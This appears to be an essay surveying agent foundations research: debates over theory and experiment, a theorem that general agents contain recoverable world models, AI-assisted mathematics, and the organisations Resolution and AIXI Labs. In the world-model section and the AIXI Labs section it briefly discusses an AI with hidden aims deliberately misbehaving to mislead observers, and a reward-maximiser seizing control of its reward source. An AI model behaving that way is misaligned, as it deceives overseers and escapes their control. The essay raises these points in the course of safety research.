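Ngo answered that the standard theory has many anomalies, which suggest that a better theory remains to be found. He compared this to physics before Einstein, when equations involving space and time made accurate predictions even though physicists misunderstood both. Wyeth replied that science outside physics seldom advances by replacing one elegant theory with another. Someone else pointed out that a theory of limited agents should become the theory of ideal agents as the limits disappear. Wyeth agreed that a clean theory would have this property, but did not think this proved that one exists.

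Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on logical induction with Garrabrant, questioned the comparison with life. Biologists knew a great deal about living things before Darwin, and more by 1900, but they still lacked ideas that now seem fundamental, such as how genes regulate one another. People in that position can't easily tell what they are missing. Benson-Tilsen also argued that an agent that can rewrite itself may discard any part researchers have learned to control, so they need to know which parts will last. Wyeth preferred to study narrower questions, such as how an AI could reliably accept correction. He pointed out that programmers can write programs they can verify, even though no method can verify every program.

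The results so far fit Wyeth's view slightly better. The most general theorems about embedded agents and logical uncertainty concern reasoners that nobody could run. In the search for practical algorithms, Kosoy and Pathak found that small changes to a problem can make it intractable. But very few people have worked on this, and for little more than a decade, so the lack of a simple theory is weak evidence that there isn't one. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, a post from June 2026, says the goal is so remote that progress never seems to bring it closer, but acknowledges that nobody has a principled argument that it is impossible.

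### Theory without experiments

People often ask researchers in agent foundations what experiments they plan to do. Altair finds the question awkward. He argues that powerful agents don't exist yet and that creating them for study would be too dangerous. He also says that current AI models don't display what he is trying to understand. In his view, researchers have enough information about agents and need to understand it better by finding the right definitions and proving theorems.

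Altair's main comparison is with the theory of computation. A computer can compute the same things whether it uses gears or transistors, so once mathematicians had a good definition of computation, they could make progress without building anything. More recently, researchers worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had a quantum computer. Altair also suggested that Turing developed his theory to build better computers, but readers corrected him, since Turing wrote his 1936 paper to answer a question in pure mathematics.

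In the longest criticism, an anonymous commenter on *Agent foundations* objects that people remember the abstract mathematics that proved useful and forget the far larger amount that did not. The commenter adds that computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory. The commenter also rejects the claim that there is nothing to experiment on, because humans are intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, and anyone can cheaply test AI models. If a theory has no implications for either, the commenter sees no reason to trust it about the first dangerous systems. The commenter especially wants to know which parts of human or machine thinking the idea of an agent describes well, and doubts that anyone could learn this without observation.

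Another reader answered with examples of concepts that came more from thought than from experiment, including Einstein's account of simultaneity and Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal". The critic replied that scientists accepted such ideas only after testing them. This is a good reply to someone who never intends to test a theory, but Altair does intend to. He said he constantly checks his assumptions against what he knows of the world, and will look for concrete applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims. After more than three years of work, he did not yet have such a theory, and he thought it might take a few more.

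A reader named Nate Showell compared the field to string theory, whose critics say it concerns energies too high for any experiment to reach. He asked for a testable prediction about current or near-future systems. Wyeth replied with his earlier prediction that language models, even without special training, would be reasonably good at forecasting sequences drawn from Solomonoff's universal distribution, which favours patterns that short programs can produce. A test apparently confirmed this. Wyeth also cited a result by Peter Bloem that first training a model on a similar task improved its later predictions of text. He described the link to theory as very loose. These results support the idea that language models resemble an ideal predictor in some respects, but they are not direct evidence about whether a model is safe.

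A similar argument broke out in June 2026 over *Agent Foundations Reminds Me of Continental Philosophy*. The essay compares the field to the work of the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who expressed his ideas in algebraic symbols without making them more precise or easier to test. It warns against building theories on theories until they become "castles in the sky". Its author later clarified that the essay was not a case against agent foundations as such, and mainly asked researchers to state their assumptions.

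One reader complained more specifically that the field has had since 2014 to develop mathematics that supposedly applies to any agent, and since 2022 has had AI systems that can at least imitate agents, yet researchers mostly just ask models what they would do in Newcomb's problem. They could instead look inside ChatGPT for signs of logical induction or functional decision theory. The reader thought this would be interesting even if they found none, since the failure might reveal why the mathematics doesn't apply.

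Defenders replied that nobody can do experiments on superintelligence before it exists. Others thought that present systems are still informative, because the first superintelligent systems will probably develop from them. That seems right for the near future, but it becomes less certain if AI systems invent new kinds of AI. A theory that applied to any agent would then be especially valuable. Testing it on today's systems would still be worthwhile, because a theory of all agents is wrong if it fails for any of them.

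### A theorem about world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., ICML 2025) presents a theorem that is a good test of whether general mathematics about agents can lead to conclusions about trained systems. Some learning agents build a model of what their actions will do and use it to plan, while others, called model-free, learn only which actions work. The paper addresses the old question in machine learning of whether a flexible agent could do without a model.

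The theorem's answer is no. Any agent that does well enough at a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and an observer can recover that model from the agent's behaviour. The main assumptions are:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and it is possible to get from any state to any other.
- What happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action.
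- The agent can see the whole state.
- The agent accepts goals from outside, and always acts the same way when it has the same goal and history.
- For every goal in the set, its chance of success is close to the best possible.

The proof recovers the model by giving the agent different goals and examining what it does. For example, suppose a robot has a switch that works 70% of the time, though the observer doesn't know this. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

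1. It presses a red button, then tries the switch 100 times, and the switch works at most k times.
2. It presses a blue button, then tries the switch 100 times, and the switch works more than k times.

If k is 50, the robot should press blue, and if k is 90, it should press red. As k rises, a perfect agent first presses red at 70, so the observer can infer that the switch works about 70% of the time. An imperfect agent also allows this inference, because if its chance of success is always at least 80% of the best possible, it must first press red at 69, 70 or 71.

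Longer goals give more precise estimates. With only one try, the robot would only need to know whether the switch works more than half the time. The observer can build a complete model of the environment by repeating the estimate for every state and action.

In the theorem, an observer infers an agent's world model from its behaviour and its goal. This complements two familiar methods. In planning, an agent uses a goal and a world model to work out what to do. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer infers someone's goal from their behaviour and a world model.

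For engineers, the theorem implies that training an agent without an explicit model doesn't avoid the difficulty of learning how the world works, because a sufficiently capable agent will have learned it anyway. If some part of the world is too complicated to model accurately, no training method can produce an agent that reliably achieves a wide range of long-term goals there. These conclusions apply to any agent that meets the assumptions, whatever it is made of, which is the sort of generality Altair hopes for.

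A vast table listing the right action for every goal and situation would also satisfy the theorem, so the model need not be a separate component that researchers could find inside a network. The theorem also covers more than many practical systems need, because a useful world model only has to capture the properties that matter for its purpose, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of the original assumptions and shows that an observer can recover a model even if the agent can handle only goals with two alternatives, like the robot's.

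In principle, developers could use this method to find out what a system expects to happen before they rely on it. But the method assumes that the system pursues whatever goal it is given. An AI with hidden aims might deliberately press the wrong button, and the observer would recover a false model. The original theorem also puts the agent in Alexei's position, outside a world that it can see completely. The theorem shows that a general theory of agents can produce useful results, but it doesn't solve any of the four problems.

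### What cheaper proofs change

AI became much better at mathematics during 2026. When the nonprofit Resolution announced its launch, it cited the disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. AI systems have since settled far more famous problems. If they can prove theorems quickly and cheaply, a small field could produce results that would once have taken it decades.

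Many questions in agent foundations are now suitable for an AI to try to prove. Bell and colleagues could not prove that certain learners keep changing their favourite action forever in a version of rock-paper-scissors. Wyeth and Hutter did not know whether their partial fix for joint AIXI works in environments that involve chance. Both are precise questions with definite answers. But nobody can ask an AI to prove what would follow if a decision procedure gave a different output from its actual one, because there is no agreed definition of "would follow".

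Proofs have seldom been the main obstacle in this field. In 2016, for example, one outside reviewer found the theorems in *Inductive Coherence* correct but not very interesting. *Resolution* suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and judges that AI systems are still worse than the best human researchers at deciding which theorems are worth proving. A computer can check a proof, but it can't check in the same way whether a definition of "agent" or "trust" captures what people care about.

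Faster proofs can still help with definitions. A researcher who proposes a definition usually finds its faults by working out what follows from it. If an AI can do this in an hour instead of a month, the researcher can reject bad definitions sooner and try more alternatives. But faster proofs could also lead researchers to publish many correct theorems about the wrong concepts, and reviewers could have trouble telling which ones matter.

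The field has begun to use AI in this way. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a LessWrong post from October, continues the earlier work on agents whose present and future selves fail to cooperate. Its author developed the mathematics with "substantial AI assistance". The post introduces new kinds of equilibrium, so much of the work was choosing definitions.

In March 2026, a LessWrong user asked how useful AI was for agent foundations. A reply in *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* said that AI had dramatically sped up one group's programming even before Anthropic released Claude Fable. The group could quickly get simple experiments from AI, but thought it had mediocre taste. For everything else, it was "mostly Google Search Plus Plus". This is one group's opinion, and models have improved quickly, but it fits the idea that AI helps more with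 well-defined tasks than with deciding what to study.

### Resolution and AIXI Labs

Two organisations that launched in 2026 are trying to connect theory to the systems that companies train. Resolution, originally called Sequent, brings together researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads it. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, and much more if its automated research goes well. Agent foundations is only one of its interests, alongside learning theory and ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

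Resolution's founders hope to prove results of the form "if training satisfies these conditions, unsafe behaviour becomes rare given enough data and time", and then to bring real training as close to those conditions as possible. They don't expect to prove that a neural network is safe. They also expect theory to help them manage automated research, because an AI can run thousands of experiments, many with misleading results, and a mathematical argument can help pick out the promising ones. They admit that none of their approaches is likely to succeed alone, that automation may not work in time, and that no similar nonprofit has yet changed how companies train their largest models.

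AIXI Labs, which launched in July with Wyeth among its leaders, is closer to traditional agent foundations. It studies variants of AIXI, including cautious ones based on work by Michael Cohen, and plans to adapt the most promising safety measures to agents built from language models. It also aims to make the scientific case that superintelligence is dangerous. Its founders think agents that keep learning over long periods become more like AIXI as they grow more powerful, but they say this claim needs a more rigorous basis. They also say they have yet to settle how to model an agent that reasons about its own improvement.

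One reader of the announcement doubted that real systems are becoming more like AIXI. AIXI is designed to maximise the reward it receives, so a sufficiently capable version would seize control of whatever produces that reward. Developers use reward as a signal to shape a model's behaviour, usually over short tasks and after training the model on a great deal of human text. The reader argued that developers will keep using methods that make this signal work, so their systems may never come to resemble AIXI. This is a serious objection to drawing conclusions about language models directly from AIXI's failures. It would be weaker if developers moved to much longer tasks, where it is harder to judge whether the system has done what they wanted.

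Another reader worried that a practical version of AIXI would be dangerous. Rice and Manheim record a similar concern about agent foundations in general, and Wei Dai gave it as a reason for stopping his research on decision theory. AIXI Labs replied that it does not want anyone to train language models to be more like AIXI, and that only useless safety research could be completely free of this risk.

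The announcement adds that Wyeth is moving from curiosity-driven agent foundations towards more direct safety research. He has become more convinced that superintelligence may arrive soon, partly because his earlier views about the limits of language models led to poor predictions.
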